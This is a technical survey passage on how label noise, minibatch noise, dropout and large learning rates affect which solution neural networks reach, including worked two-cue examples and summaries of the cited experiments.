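Unlike diagonal networks, ordinary networks mix their inputs. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a network with one output and m hidden neurons, each with a vector w of incoming weights and one outgoing weight a. They call training lazy as long as no neuron's incoming weights have moved by more than 1/√m.

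They proved that under label noise, with high probability, every neuron leaves this regime by step

384·√(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

where σ is the size of the label errors. The number of steps grows as 1/η², as it does for other drift under label noise, and wider networks escape sooner. The mechanism is again the shrinking imbalance. If r is the gap between the output and the noisy label, one step changes |w|² − a² by

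η²r²(a²|x|² − (w·x)²)

The outgoing weight a starts small, so the negative term usually dominates. Label noise makes a oscillate, and each oscillation shortens w a little.

Zhang and colleagues describe a second phase, in which all the weights are small and the neurons turn toward the direction of the target. However, they don't prove that a single run of label-noise SGD goes through both phases. To show that the incoming weights shrink far enough, they replace the outgoing weights with a simple random process that jumps between three values. Their analysis of the second phase uses noiseless gradient descent and assumes that the weights are already small. The learning rate also has to be extremely small, below 1/C⁹⁶ for a large constant C, which would be about 10⁻²⁹ even if C were only 2.

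The second-phase analysis also assumes at least 1/η² training examples, which under these conditions is far more than the number of input dimensions. Only one linear function can fit that many Gaussian examples exactly, so lazy training and feature learning would produce the same function in this setting, with different weights. The theory explains how label noise can end lazy training, but it can't show that this change makes a network rely on different features.

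They also ran experiments outside these conditions, training a WideResNet, a wide image classifier, on 64 images from CIFAR-10. Without label noise, its loss curves stayed close to those of a linear approximation around the initial weights. With label noise, the curves moved away from the approximation and the first-layer weights shrank noticeably. Full-batch sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, caused a similar departure from lazy training. The shift therefore doesn't require random noise.

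They also trained ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set while randomly changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points. When they removed the same proportion of weights from each trained network, the networks trained with label noise stayed more accurate. This suggests those networks depend on fewer weights, though not necessarily on fewer cues.

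### Does noise change the order of learning?

If training stops before a network has learned everything in the data, the features it learned first have the most influence on its predictions. Noise could then affect the result by changing the order in which the network learns features. Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks that start with small weights and so are already learning features. The singular values of the target matrix give the strengths of its components. Noise delayed the learning of these components but did not change their order.

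In a two-layer network without noise, the learned amount w of a component with strength s grows at the rate

2(s − w)w

The growth rate of w is at first approximately 2sw, so a component with strength 1.0 grows 2.5 times as fast, relative to its current size, as one with strength 0.4. The theory predicts that with exact labels and two layers, the variance of the minibatch noise in w is proportional to (s − w)²w². The variance is tiny before the network starts to learn the component, largest when the component is half learned, and zero when learning is complete. In a four-layer network, it peaks when the component is 60% learned.

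Corlouer and colleagues compared these predictions with SGD on 12 × 12 matrices, mainly in networks with two or four layers. The target components had strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the batch size was 1 and the learning rate was 0.005. As predicted, the noise along each component peaked before the network had fully learned that component, even though the SGD runs only partly satisfied the assumptions that the layers are balanced and the components don't interact. The predicted timing was less accurate. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the components, while a simulation of the continuous-time model took about 30.

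The unchanged order is evidence that minibatch noise doesn't reorder components with clearly different strengths. This result doesn't conflict with the sparse solutions in diagonal networks, because here a stream of new examples determines the whole target matrix, leaving no unnecessary features for noise to remove. Components with nearly equal strengths would be a harder test, since small random differences in early growth could determine which one the network learns first.

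## If two cues predict equally well, does the drift pick one?

Label noise leads a diagonal linear network to a sparse solution when one sparse solution has a lower Hessian trace than every other. Two cues that carry the same information may leave no such solution. In the two-cue problem, x₂ = c·x₁ in every training example, and a diagonal network is small enough to solve that problem by hand. Its output is

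f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

Suppose x₁ = 1 and the label is 1 in every example. The coefficients β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂ fit the data whenever β₁ + cβ₂ = 1. As Li and colleagues proved, label noise with a small learning rate moves the weights toward a lower trace. For given coefficients, the lowest trace is

2(|β₁| + c²|β₂|)

### Equal cues

When c = 1, the coefficients must sum to 1, and the lowest trace is 2(|β₁| + |β₂|). This equals 2 for every split without a negative coefficient, including (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0.3, 0.7). It is higher when the cues partly cancel, reaching 10 for (3, −2). The drift therefore removes the cancellation, but it doesn't select among the non-negative splits, because they all have the same lowest trace.

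The individual steps show which split a run reaches. Let r be the gap between the output and the noisy label. A step multiplies both sums, u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂, by 1 − ηr, and both differences, u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂, by 1 + ηr. The ratio of the two sums therefore never changes, whatever the noise does. Label noise shrinks the differences to zero, as on the hyperbola, and each coefficient then equals a quarter of its squared sum. The final share of the prediction that rests on cue 1 is

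(u₁ + v₁)² / [(u₁ + v₁)² + (u₂ + v₂)²]

with the starting weights on the right-hand side.

Suppose a run starts at u₁ = 2, v₁ = 0 and u₂ = v₂ = 1. It already fits the data using only cue 2, so noiseless gradient descent stays there. Label noise lowers the trace from 6 to 2, and because u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂ start out equal, the run ends with a weight of ½ on each cue. This changes the function, since the output on a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 rises from 0 to ½. If cue 1's starting sum had been twice cue 2's, the weights would have split 80:20 in favor of cue 1.

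Two runs with the same starting weights end with the same split between the cues, apart from the remaining jitter, even if their label noise differs. The split can vary widely between starting points. If the four starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, each cue's share of the prediction follows the arcsine distribution, which is highest near 0 and 1. One cue accounts for more than 90% of the prediction in about 41% of runs, and the split is between 40:60 and 60:40 in only 13%. Noiseless gradient descent from small weights produces almost the same spread, so label noise has little effect on how much these runs differ.

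Much of this spread comes from having only one pair of weights per cue. If 100 pairs contributed to each coefficient, the same calculation would give shares with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around one half, compared with 35 for a single pair. The runs would give similar shares because their starting weights average out, not because of noise.

When the cues are equal, label noise can't move runs toward using only one, because it can't change the ratio of the sums. This holds even though Aladrah and colleagues calculated that weight space near balance is concentrated around small coefficients, which might suggest that runs should end up using one cue.

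### Noise equilibrium and the choice it leaves open

A theorem in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to rule out this dependence on the starting weights. It concerns continuous symmetries, which are gradual changes to the weights that leave the loss on every example unchanged. On the hyperbola, for instance, one can multiply w₁ by any positive number and divide w₂ by the same number. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each such symmetry, here the imbalance w₁² − w₂². SGD changes that quantity until the gradients of the two weights are equally noisy.

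Ziyin and colleagues call this point a noise equilibrium. They proved that each line of weights connected by one of these symmetries has exactly one equilibrium, possibly at infinity, provided the noise doesn't vanish, and that SGD moves toward it. In the two-weight network, the gradient noise for each weight is proportional to the square of the other weight, so the weights have equal size at equilibrium.

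The theorem also explains why the cues stop cancelling. When c = 1, the diagonal network behaves on the training data exactly like a linear network with one input and two neurons. Ziyin and colleagues showed that SGD moves such a network to a solution in which all neurons contribute with the same sign. The corresponding two-cue solutions have no negative coefficient.

But the theorem covers only symmetries that stretch or shrink the weights along fixed, perpendicular directions. Once the weights are balanced, shifting reliance from one equally predictive cue to the other instead changes the two sums while keeping the total of their squares fixed, which amounts to rotating a point around a circle. Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of freedom in their larger linear networks, where noise determined how much each layer stretched its input, but the starting weights determined the rotation.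 The result is therefore independent of the starting weights along each line the theorem covers, but not across the whole set of solutions.

Noise can still strongly affect the hidden representations that a nonlinear network learns. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer tanh network for 10,000 steps to reproduce its 40 inputs from noisy labels, with five times as much noise variance on one output as on the others. SGD produced hidden representations close to those predicted for a linear network, while full-batch gradient descent produced very different ones. The inputs varied in all 40 directions, so the experiment had no equally predictive cues and can't show whether noise would favor one over another.

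### When one cue has a smaller scale

The tie breaks once c falls below 1. Using cue 1 alone requires β₁ = 1 and gives a trace of 2. Using cue 2 alone requires the larger coefficient 1/c, but its inputs contribute c² to the trace, so the total is 2c. The drift favours the cue with the smaller values. For c = 0.5, three of the possible solutions are:

| Solution | Coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Lowest trace | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
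|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal contributions | (½, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | ½ |
| Cue 2 alone | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The trace and the sum of absolute values rank these solutions in opposite orders. Noiseless descent from very small weights minimises the sum of absolute values, so it selects cue 1. This happens because cue 1's weights grow faster. If all four weights start at 0.01, cue 1 supplies about 99.5% of the prediction and cue 2 about 0.5% by the time the network fits the data.

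Label noise slowly reverses this preference. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the cues contribute equally after about 200,000 more steps, and cue 1's contribution falls to 0.5% after another 120,000. With label errors a tenth of that size, both stages take 100 times longer. The model therefore relies on the larger cue if training stops early and shifts to the smaller one only if training continues long enough, although the training loss is nearly the same in both cases.

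Even and colleagues' formula for the effective starting size gives nearly the same timing. Finite steps shrink the effective starting size faster for cue 1 than for cue 2, because the loss has a steeper slope for β₁. If g is that slope and α is the original starting size, the preference switches to cue 2 once the sum of η²g² over all steps exceeds 2 ln(1/α)/c, which is about 18 for α = 0.01 and c = 0.5. Label noise adds roughly η²σ² to this sum at every step, so the switch takes about 180,000 steps when η = 0.01 and σ = 1. Fitting the data without noise adds less than 0.5 in total, even at η = 0.1, which is far too little to cause the switch.

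Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues use a very similar case to illustrate when label noise selects a unique set of inputs. They consider one training example with two positive inputs and a network whose coefficients are squared weights. Only the smaller input meets their condition for survival. If the inputs are equal, neither does, and the paper excludes this case as "pathological". It is special because, in their equation for the noise, equal inputs receive identical percentage changes in their coefficients, so the ratio between the coefficients stays the same as it was at the start of training.

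The preference also weakens gradually as the cues' scales get closer. Once the prediction depends mostly on cue 2, β₁ shrinks by a fraction (1 − c)η²σ² per step. At η = 0.01 and σ = 1, β₁ halves every 14,000 steps if c = 0.5, but only every 690,000 steps if c = 0.99. So two cues that differ in scale by 1% are effectively tied in most training runs.

### How noise can remove a useful cue

The losing cue disappears through a process that Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied more generally. Suppose the gradient would make a small weight grow in proportion to its size at rate a, and noise of standard deviation σ also acts in proportion to the weight. Each step multiplies the weight by

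1 + η(a + ξ)

where ξ is the noise. The average of the logarithm of this factor is approximately ηa − η²σ²/2. The weight therefore tends to zero if

a < ησ²/2

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the growth rate a = 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.05. After 1,000 steps, the average weight over many runs is about seven times its starting value, but the typical weight has shrunk to a twentieth of its starting value. A few runs with unusually favourable noise account for the high average.

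The two-cue result follows from this rule. Suppose c = 0.5 and the prediction relies on cue 2. Label noise shrinks cue 2's weights, so the output settles slightly below the label, where the gradient offsets the shrinkage. The average shortfall is cησ²/2. This shortfall also makes cue 1's weights grow at rate cησ²/2, but that is below their threshold of ησ²/2, so cue 1's weights vanish. When c = 1, the growth rate equals the threshold, and neither cue's weights grow relative to the other's.

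A cue can also vanish when nothing else can replace it. Chen and colleagues proved, using a continuous-time model, that label noise draws both weights of a single neuron to zero if the learning rate times the noise variance is large enough compared with the slope of the best linear fit. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the noise variance would have to exceed 20 to remove a cue whose correct coefficient is 1, but only 0.02 if the coefficient is 0.001. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues similarly found that strong enough label noise drives every coefficient in their network to zero, so the network learns nothing.

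If a cue's two weights, u and v, are both exactly zero, no batch or label error can move them, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Chen and colleagues use the term "invariant set" for a set of weights that SGD can't leave. A run normally approaches such a set without reaching it exactly, so a later change in the data or the learning rate can make the cue's weights grow again, but only after a delay. If the loss had a constant slope of 1 and η were 0.01, two weights of one millionth would need about 1,400 steps to grow to size 1.

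Invariant sets also arise from symmetries between parts of a network. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Noise can pull neurons that start out different into this state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a loss that has two equally deep minima at θ = ±√μ and a peak between them at zero. With weak noise, runs gather around the two minima. If the noise is proportional to θ and its variance exceeds 2μ per unit of time, every run collapses to zero, which restores the symmetry between left and right but has a higher loss.

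The equal-cue problem also has an invariant set of this kind, in which both cues have the same weights. Label noise doesn't pull runs into it, because the ratio of the sums stays constant. A symmetric solution can therefore trap SGD without attracting runs that start elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues searched image classifiers for neurons that had nearly vanished or become nearly identical. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with a smoother activation, and found large clusters of neurons with almost the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before lowering it to 0.01 also left fewer, and it improved test accuracy even though the training loss had long since levelled off. These results are averages over eight runs.

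This is fairly good evidence for collapse at high learning rates, but the batch-size results fit the theory less well. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so they should have intensified the collapse, but the number of independent neurons changed in a complicated way. The counts are also weak evidence about cues. One neuron with larger weights can replace two identical ones, so merging them need not remove any information about colour or shape.

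### What symmetry guarantees

Suppose that swapping two equally predictive cues leaves the training data, the network and the distributions of the starting weights and noise unchanged. Take any run, swap the starting weights attached to the two cues, and swap the noise to match. At every step, the new run has the same weights as the original, but with the cues swapped. If the original run ends with 70% of its prediction resting on cue 1, the new run ends with 30%. Both runs were equally likely, so even without calculating the drift, we know that the share resting on cue 1 must be distributed symmetrically around one half.

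Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) state this property formally in *On the non-universality of deep learning* and use it to prove limits on what networks can learn. If a fully connected network's first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution, reordering the input coordinates before training gives the same distribution of functions as reordering them afterwards. The result holds throughout training and doesn't require a small learning rate or a particular kind of solution manifold.

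Symmetry between the cues allows every run to use both equally, but it also allows half the runs to use only cue 1 and the other half only cue 2. In the diagonal network under label noise, the starting weights determine which cues a run uses. If noise acted independently on each weight, the ratio of the sums would change randomly, and runs with identical starting weights could end up using different cues.

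If noise affects both cues in the same way, it can't make every run rely on the same one, because a distribution concentrated on cue 1 would not be symmetric. If every run ends with the same split between the cues, that split must be half and half. If nearly all seeds favour one cue, as they did when networks relied on colour over other equally predictive cues, then swapping the cues must change something that matters to training, such as their scale or how easily the network can extract them.

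*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem about how much a model relies on each feature. If swapping two correlated features leaves the average loss unchanged, then for every model that relies more on one, there is an equally good model that relies more on the other. The theorem covers neural networks, the Lasso and models built from decision trees. It does not imply that training finds both models equally often, which also requires the training procedure to be symmetric.

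### Cues that feed into the same neurons

The diagonal network gives each cue its own pair of weights, and the drift's preference for the smaller cue depends on that. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron receives both cues. Let w₁ and w₂ be one neuron's weights on them. On the training data, its input is

(w₁ + c·w₂)x₁

plus whatever comes from other inputs. As in the linear two-cue predictor, every gradient for these weights points along (1, c), so neither minibatch noise nor label noise can change c·w₁ − w₂.

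If the first-layer weights start close to zero, w₂ ends close to c·w₁ in any neuron whose weights have grown much larger than they began. Cue 1's share of the neuron's input from the two cues is then 1/(1 + c²), which is half for equal cues and 80% for c = 0.5. In a diagonal network with c = 0.5, label noise would eventually reduce cue 1's share to zero. Runs with different seeds agree on the 1/(1 + c²) share, and would do so equally well without noise. Larger starting weights leave a lasting difference between seeds, which weight decay can shrink but label noise can't.

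This calculation requires the cues to be exactly proportional inputs to the same layer. Colour and shape in an image don't meet this condition, because they occupy many of the same pixels in ratios that vary from one image to the next. A network can therefore build separate neurons for them, and noise may then favour one over the other.

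## Does dropout make a network use both cues?

Minibatch noise and label noise can't change how a linear predictor divides its reliance between two proportional cues, but dropout can if it acts on the cues. At each step, input dropout independently sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p to keep each input's average the same. When dropout removes cue 2 and keeps cue 1, the gradient changes only cue 1's coefficient, instead of changing both in a fixed ratio.

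To see where this leads, write dropout as multiplying each input xⱼ by 1 + ζⱼ, where ζⱼ is −1 with probability p and p/(1 − p) otherwise. These random numbers average to zero and have variance p/(1 − p). If the predictor outputs f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … for an example with label y, its error under dropout is

(f − y) + β₁x₁ζ₁ + β₂x₂ζ₂ + …

Squaring this and averaging over the random numbers removes all the cross terms, because the ζⱼ are independent and average to zero. That leaves

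(f − y)² + p/(1 − p) × (β₁²x₁² + β₂²x₂² + …)

Averaged over the examples, the second part penalizes each squared coefficient in proportion to the mean square of its input. In *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, Grosse (2022) credits this result for linear regression to the 2014 dropout paper by Srivastava and colleagues.

### The same answer from every seed

In the two-cue problem, x₂ = c·x₁, and we can set x₁ and the label to 1. Cue 1 then contributes β₁ to the prediction and cue 2 contributes cβ₂. The data require the contributions to add up to 1, and the dropout penalty is proportional to

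β₁² + (cβ₂)²

This is the sum of the squared contributions, so the scale c no longer matters. The sum is smallest when each cue contributes one half.

The case p = 50% shows why. A predictor that relies on cue 1 alone outputs 2 when dropout keeps the cue and 0 when it doesn't, so its squared error is always 1. A predictor that uses both cues equally outputs 2 when dropout keeps both, 0 when it keeps neither, and 1 when it keeps exactly one, which happens half the time, so its average squared error is ½.

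The penalised loss has a single minimum, so every run of the linear predictor approaches the same split between the cues, whatever its starting weights. The runs still fluctuate around that split, but less so at smaller learning rates. Input dropout is therefore a selector here, in the sense that its noise makes separate runs agree. When cue 1 is present and cue 2 is absent, every run outputs about ½.

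The output is about ½, not exactly ½, because dropout also shrinks the whole prediction. At the minimum, each cue contributes 1/(2 + p/(1 − p)). For p = 10% this is 0.47, so the prediction is 0.95 instead of 1. For p = 50% each cue contributes a third, and the prediction falls to two thirds. Strong dropout therefore worsens the fit to the training data as well as selecting among perfect fits.

Other methods divide the prediction between the cues differently. Adding independent noise of a fixed size to each input and applying weight decay to the two coefficients both penalise β₁² + β₂², without weighting by the inputs' scales. In a diagonal network, weight decay instead penalises the coefficients' absolute values. The table shows the share of the prediction that rests on cue 1 under weak versions of each method.

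| Method | Equal scales (c = 1) | Cue 2 half as large (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Input dropout | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed-size input noise, or weight decay on the coefficients | 50% | 80% |
| Weight decay in a diagonal network | Depends on starting weights | 100% |
| Label noise in a diagonal network | Depends on starting weights | 0% |

Input dropout penalises a linear network's coefficients in the same way however the network builds them. Shalova and colleagues analyse a network whose coefficients have the form u² − v². Dropout penalises (u² − v²)², the square of the coefficient, while label noise penalises u² + v², which can vary even when the coefficient doesn't. In their version of label noise, which perturbs every label at each step, the penalty also weakens as the number of examples grows, while the dropout penalty does not.

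Input dropout also discourages sparse solutions. In the earlier example where x₁ = x₂ + x₃ and the label equals x₁, label noise leads a diagonal network to use x₁ alone, but weak input dropout spreads the prediction over all three inputs.

However, dropout spreads the prediction equally across inputs, so a cue carried by more inputs contributes more. If three inputs carry colour and one carries shape, all on the same scale, each input contributes a quarter of the prediction, and colour contributes 75%. In an image, each cue affects many pixels, so dropping pixels independently does not guarantee an even split between colour and shape.

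### Dropping hidden units

Dropout more often acts on hidden units, the neurons between input and output. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the penalty for linear networks with one hidden layer and inputs that are uncorrelated and on the same scale. If unit i has incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, the penalty is

p/(1 − p) × (|u₁|²|v₁|² + |u₂|²|v₂|² + …)

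At the lowest penalised loss, the product |uᵢ||vᵢ| is provably the same for every hidden unit. Dropout therefore favours many units with limited influence rather than a few important ones.

The simplest example is a network with one input and two hidden units, each with equal incoming and outgoing weights. It outputs (u₁² + u₂²)x, so it reproduces its input at any point on the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1. Dropout adds a penalty proportional to u₁⁴ + u₂⁴, which on this circle is half as large when the two weights have equal size as when one is zero. Training with dropout therefore leads to one of four points, which differ only in the signs of the weights. Label noise did not select among solutions that differ by this kind of rotation.

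Dropout can spread a prediction evenly across hidden units without spreading it across the cues. Suppose two hidden units each supply half of the prediction. One could depend on cue 1 and the other on cue 2, or both could depend on cue 1. If the cues always agree in training, both arrangements give the same unit outputs and the same loss under every dropout mask, so the penalty can't favour either one. But on a test input with only cue 1 present, the network that uses both cues outputs ½, while the one that uses only cue 1 outputs 1.

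In an ordinary fully connected layer, hidden-unit dropout also can't move the weights from one arrangement to the other, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights still points along (1, c). If each unit receives input from only one cue, each cue's share of the prediction depends on how many units receive it. For example, if 80 colour units and 20 shape units contribute equally, colour supplies 80% of the prediction.

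Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the analysis to deep linear networks. For a network with one output, the lowest penalty available to a given function is

ν × (mean squared output)

where ν depends only on the dropout rate and the network's shape. Solutions that fit the same training labels have the same outputs, so this penalty is tied whenever the cues are. The theorem assumes inputs that vary in every direction, which perfectly correlated cues don't, but they are a limiting case.

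If all k hidden layers have width d, their formula for ν simplifies to

ν = (1 + p/((1 − p)d))ᵏ − 1

The penalised optimum is the unpenalised one divided by 1 + ν. With p = 50% and 100 units per layer, this shrinks the output by 1% for one hidden layer and about 3% for three. So hidden-unit dropout barely changes the function that a wide linear network computes, even though it reorganises the units.

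In networks with several outputs, dropout can even remove a feature. For these networks, Mianjy and Arora relate the dropout penalty to the squared sum of the singular values of the network's overall matrix, which favours simpler matrices. Suppose the input features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the target passes one through at strength 1 and another at strength 0.1. With two hidden units and p = 50%, their theorem gives an optimum that keeps the first feature at strength ⅔ and drops the second entirely. Both hidden units contribute equally, but only to the first feature. A layer of 100 units would keep both features, at strengths of about 0.99 and 0.09.

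Dropout imposes a similar penalty on nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Shalova and colleagues show that, when the learning rate and dropout rate are both small, training moves the network along the solution manifold, reducing the sum of the hidden units' squared contributions, averaged over the training examples. This penalty also depends only on the units' outputs during training, so it is the same for a colour detector and a shape detector if they always respond identically.

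Dropout's effect is less predictable in deeper nonlinear networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) contrasts them with generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, in which the dropout penalty is never negative and doesn't depend on the labels. Those guarantees can fail when neurons in later layers respond nonlinearly to missing inputs. The average output under dropout may then differ from the full network's output, and whether this difference raises or lowers the loss depends on the label.

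### Dropping individual weights

DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off single weights instead of whole neurons. At a perfect solution, Shalova and colleagues' regulariser for DropConnect equals the sum of the losses that would result from deleting each weight in turn. Training moves toward solutions in which deleting any one weight raises the loss only a little.

This does settle the two-cue tie in a linear network with a hidden layer. Let unit i have weights w₁ and w₂ on the cues and an outgoing weight a. Deleting w₁ changes the output by aw₁, and deleting w₂ changes it by acw₂, so the regulariser includes

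a²(w₁² + c²w₂²)

The unit's total contribution depends on w₁ + cw₂. For a given total, the extra term is smallest when both cues contribute equally, w₁ = cw₂. DropConnect can remove the connection from one cue while leaving the other in place, whereas dropping the whole unit removes both at once.

Shalova and colleagues also derive a version with Gaussian noise, in which each weight is multiplied by 1 plus a small random number. The regulariser multiplies the curvature in each weight's direction by the square of that weight. Scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves the regulariser unchanged. It is constant along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, so it causes no drift toward the balanced solutions that label noise favours.

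### Is it the penalty or the noise?

The derivations so far cover dropout's effect on the average loss. Training also samples new masks at every step, which adds noise to the gradient, and that noise might itself affect which solution training reaches. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two effects by drawing K masks for each example and averaging the resulting losses. The average loss over random masks, and therefore the penalty, is the same for every K, but the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient falls by a factor of K.

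They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in two small text collections, Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). The table gives the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out text. Lower is better.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Best weight decay | 112.04 | 137.50 |
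| Ordinary dropout (K = 1) | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| K = 8 | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| K = 32 | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| K = 8 with noise added back | 74.49 | 90.87 |

With 32 masks, dropout kept about 68% of its benefit on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2, so most of the benefit came from the penalty, but the noise clearly contributed. Adding noise back restored the results of ordinary dropout, which is strong evidence that removing the noise caused the decline. The added noise averaged to zero and imitated how the original noise depended on the network and data.

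The noise mattered less with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout, which uses one mask, and 23.14 with four masks. The penalty still helped, but the extra noise from using one mask did not. On a fifth of that data, four masks were slightly worse than one, with a perplexity of 47.40 compared with 46.05.

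Wei and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the penalty. It measures how much the predictions change when the hidden activations change, and gives an answer with predicted probability q a weight of q(1 − q). This weight is 0.25 at a probability of one half but only about 0.01 at 99%, so dropout mainly stabilises predictions the network is unsure about. When they gave every answer the same weight, perplexity on Penn Treebank got no lower than 108.76, close to the result with weight decay. The formula suggests that a classifier's penalty weakens as the network becomes confident, so classifiers may not have the steady pull toward sharing seen in the squared-loss example.

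In that two-cue example, the penalty alone produces the even split. Averaging over many masks should leave the split unchanged and reduce the random variation around it. The language experiments measured perplexity, so they can't show which part of dropout affects the choice of features in a large network.

*Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (Marusic, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) also found that sampling matters, in networks whose weights are random draws from a learned Gaussian distribution. Each training step estimated the average loss from M draws. In a linear model where the gradient's noise is as strong as its signal, sampling divides the largest learning rate that reliably lowers the average loss by 1 + 1/M, so using a single draw halves it. Deep networks roughly followed this rule. Fewer draws led to flatter solutions and better results on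 test images that differed from the training data. Unlike minibatch noise, the noise from these draws persists when the average weights fit every example. The tests measured general robustness and didn't isolate which cues the networks used.

### Do trained networks store or use more than one cue?

Model editing, which changes a fact a trained network has learned, offers some indirect evidence about redundancy. If dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, the fact should be harder to change. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, using versions pretrained with and without dropout. They shuffled the answers to factual relations, tried to edit the models to produce the new answers, and tested the edits on different phrasings.

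One editing method, MEND, which turns gradients into weight changes, succeeded significantly more often across five seeds on models trained without dropout, after enough pretraining. The other method, ReFT, which edits the network's internal representations, showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, and that ReFT is less sensitive to how far apart the copies are.

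The MEND result fits the theory that dropout spreads work across units, but it is weak evidence for redundancy. Liu and colleagues measured how easily they could edit the models but didn't count copies of each fact. Even if such copies exist, they could all respond to the same cue in the input.

*MiMu* (2025) examines cue use more directly in image classifiers trained with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both, though it doesn't vary the dropout rate. Networks trained with only the background cue did worst on a test that broke the link between cue and label, and those trained with only the watermark did better. Networks trained with both usually scored between the two, which *MiMu* attributes to reduced reliance on the background. Networks can apparently divide their reliance between cues of different strength. But a network could also get an intermediate score by using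 the background for some images and the watermark for others, which isn't the redundancy that input dropout produces in the linear example.

A stronger test of dropout would train on images in which colour and shape always agree, then test on images in which they conflict. Running several seeds each with no dropout, input dropout and hidden-unit dropout would show the average split between colour and shape and how much it varies across seeds. The theory predicts a clear effect only when dropout can remove one cue without removing the other.

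### Do large language models use dropout?

Large language models generally don't use dropout in pretraining, according to Liu and colleagues, who describe practice up to early 2025. Dropout began in 2012 with a rate of 50%. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released in 2018–2020, used 10%, and LLaMA's developers reported none in 2023. Dropout mainly prevents overfitting, and a model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to overfit.

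Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do better when pretrained without dropout. They compared versions of BERT and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. Without dropout, the models had lower loss on held-out text, the Pythia models did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better at answering questions after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of pretraining was still worse than not using it at all.

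These results make dropout an unlikely explanation for which of several equally good solutions recent large models learn during pretraining. Dropout can still have an effect during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, including the versions they had pretrained without it.

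## Can a large learning rate select a solution without any noise?

Full-batch gradient descent uses the exact gradient at every step, so the starting weights determine the whole run. The learning rate can still rule out some solutions. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the sharpest direction by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the sharpness. If S is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a sharpness of 190, the multiplier is −0.9 and the oscillation dies out. At 210, it is −1.1 and the distance grows a hundredfold in about 48 steps.

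In 2021, a team led by Jeremy Cohen found that successful full-batch training usually reaches this threshold. The sharpness of their networks rose during training until it was about 2/η, then hovered there. The loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. The team named this regime the edge of stability.

Progressive sharpening, the rise in sharpness that leads to the edge of stability, still has no complete explanation. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises this way only if it would stabilise above its starting level and the learning rate allows the increase.

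Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss began to rise. But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the cycle began again. From about step 3,600, a second eigenvalue was also at the threshold.

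### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden drop in 2023, using the same third-derivative term that makes label noise push weights along a valley. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The third has the same sign on both sides of the valley, as with label noise, and a step against it lowers the sharpness, an effect called self-stabilisation. When the oscillation grows tenfold, the third term grows a hundredfold, so the sharpness barely changes at first and then falls quickly.

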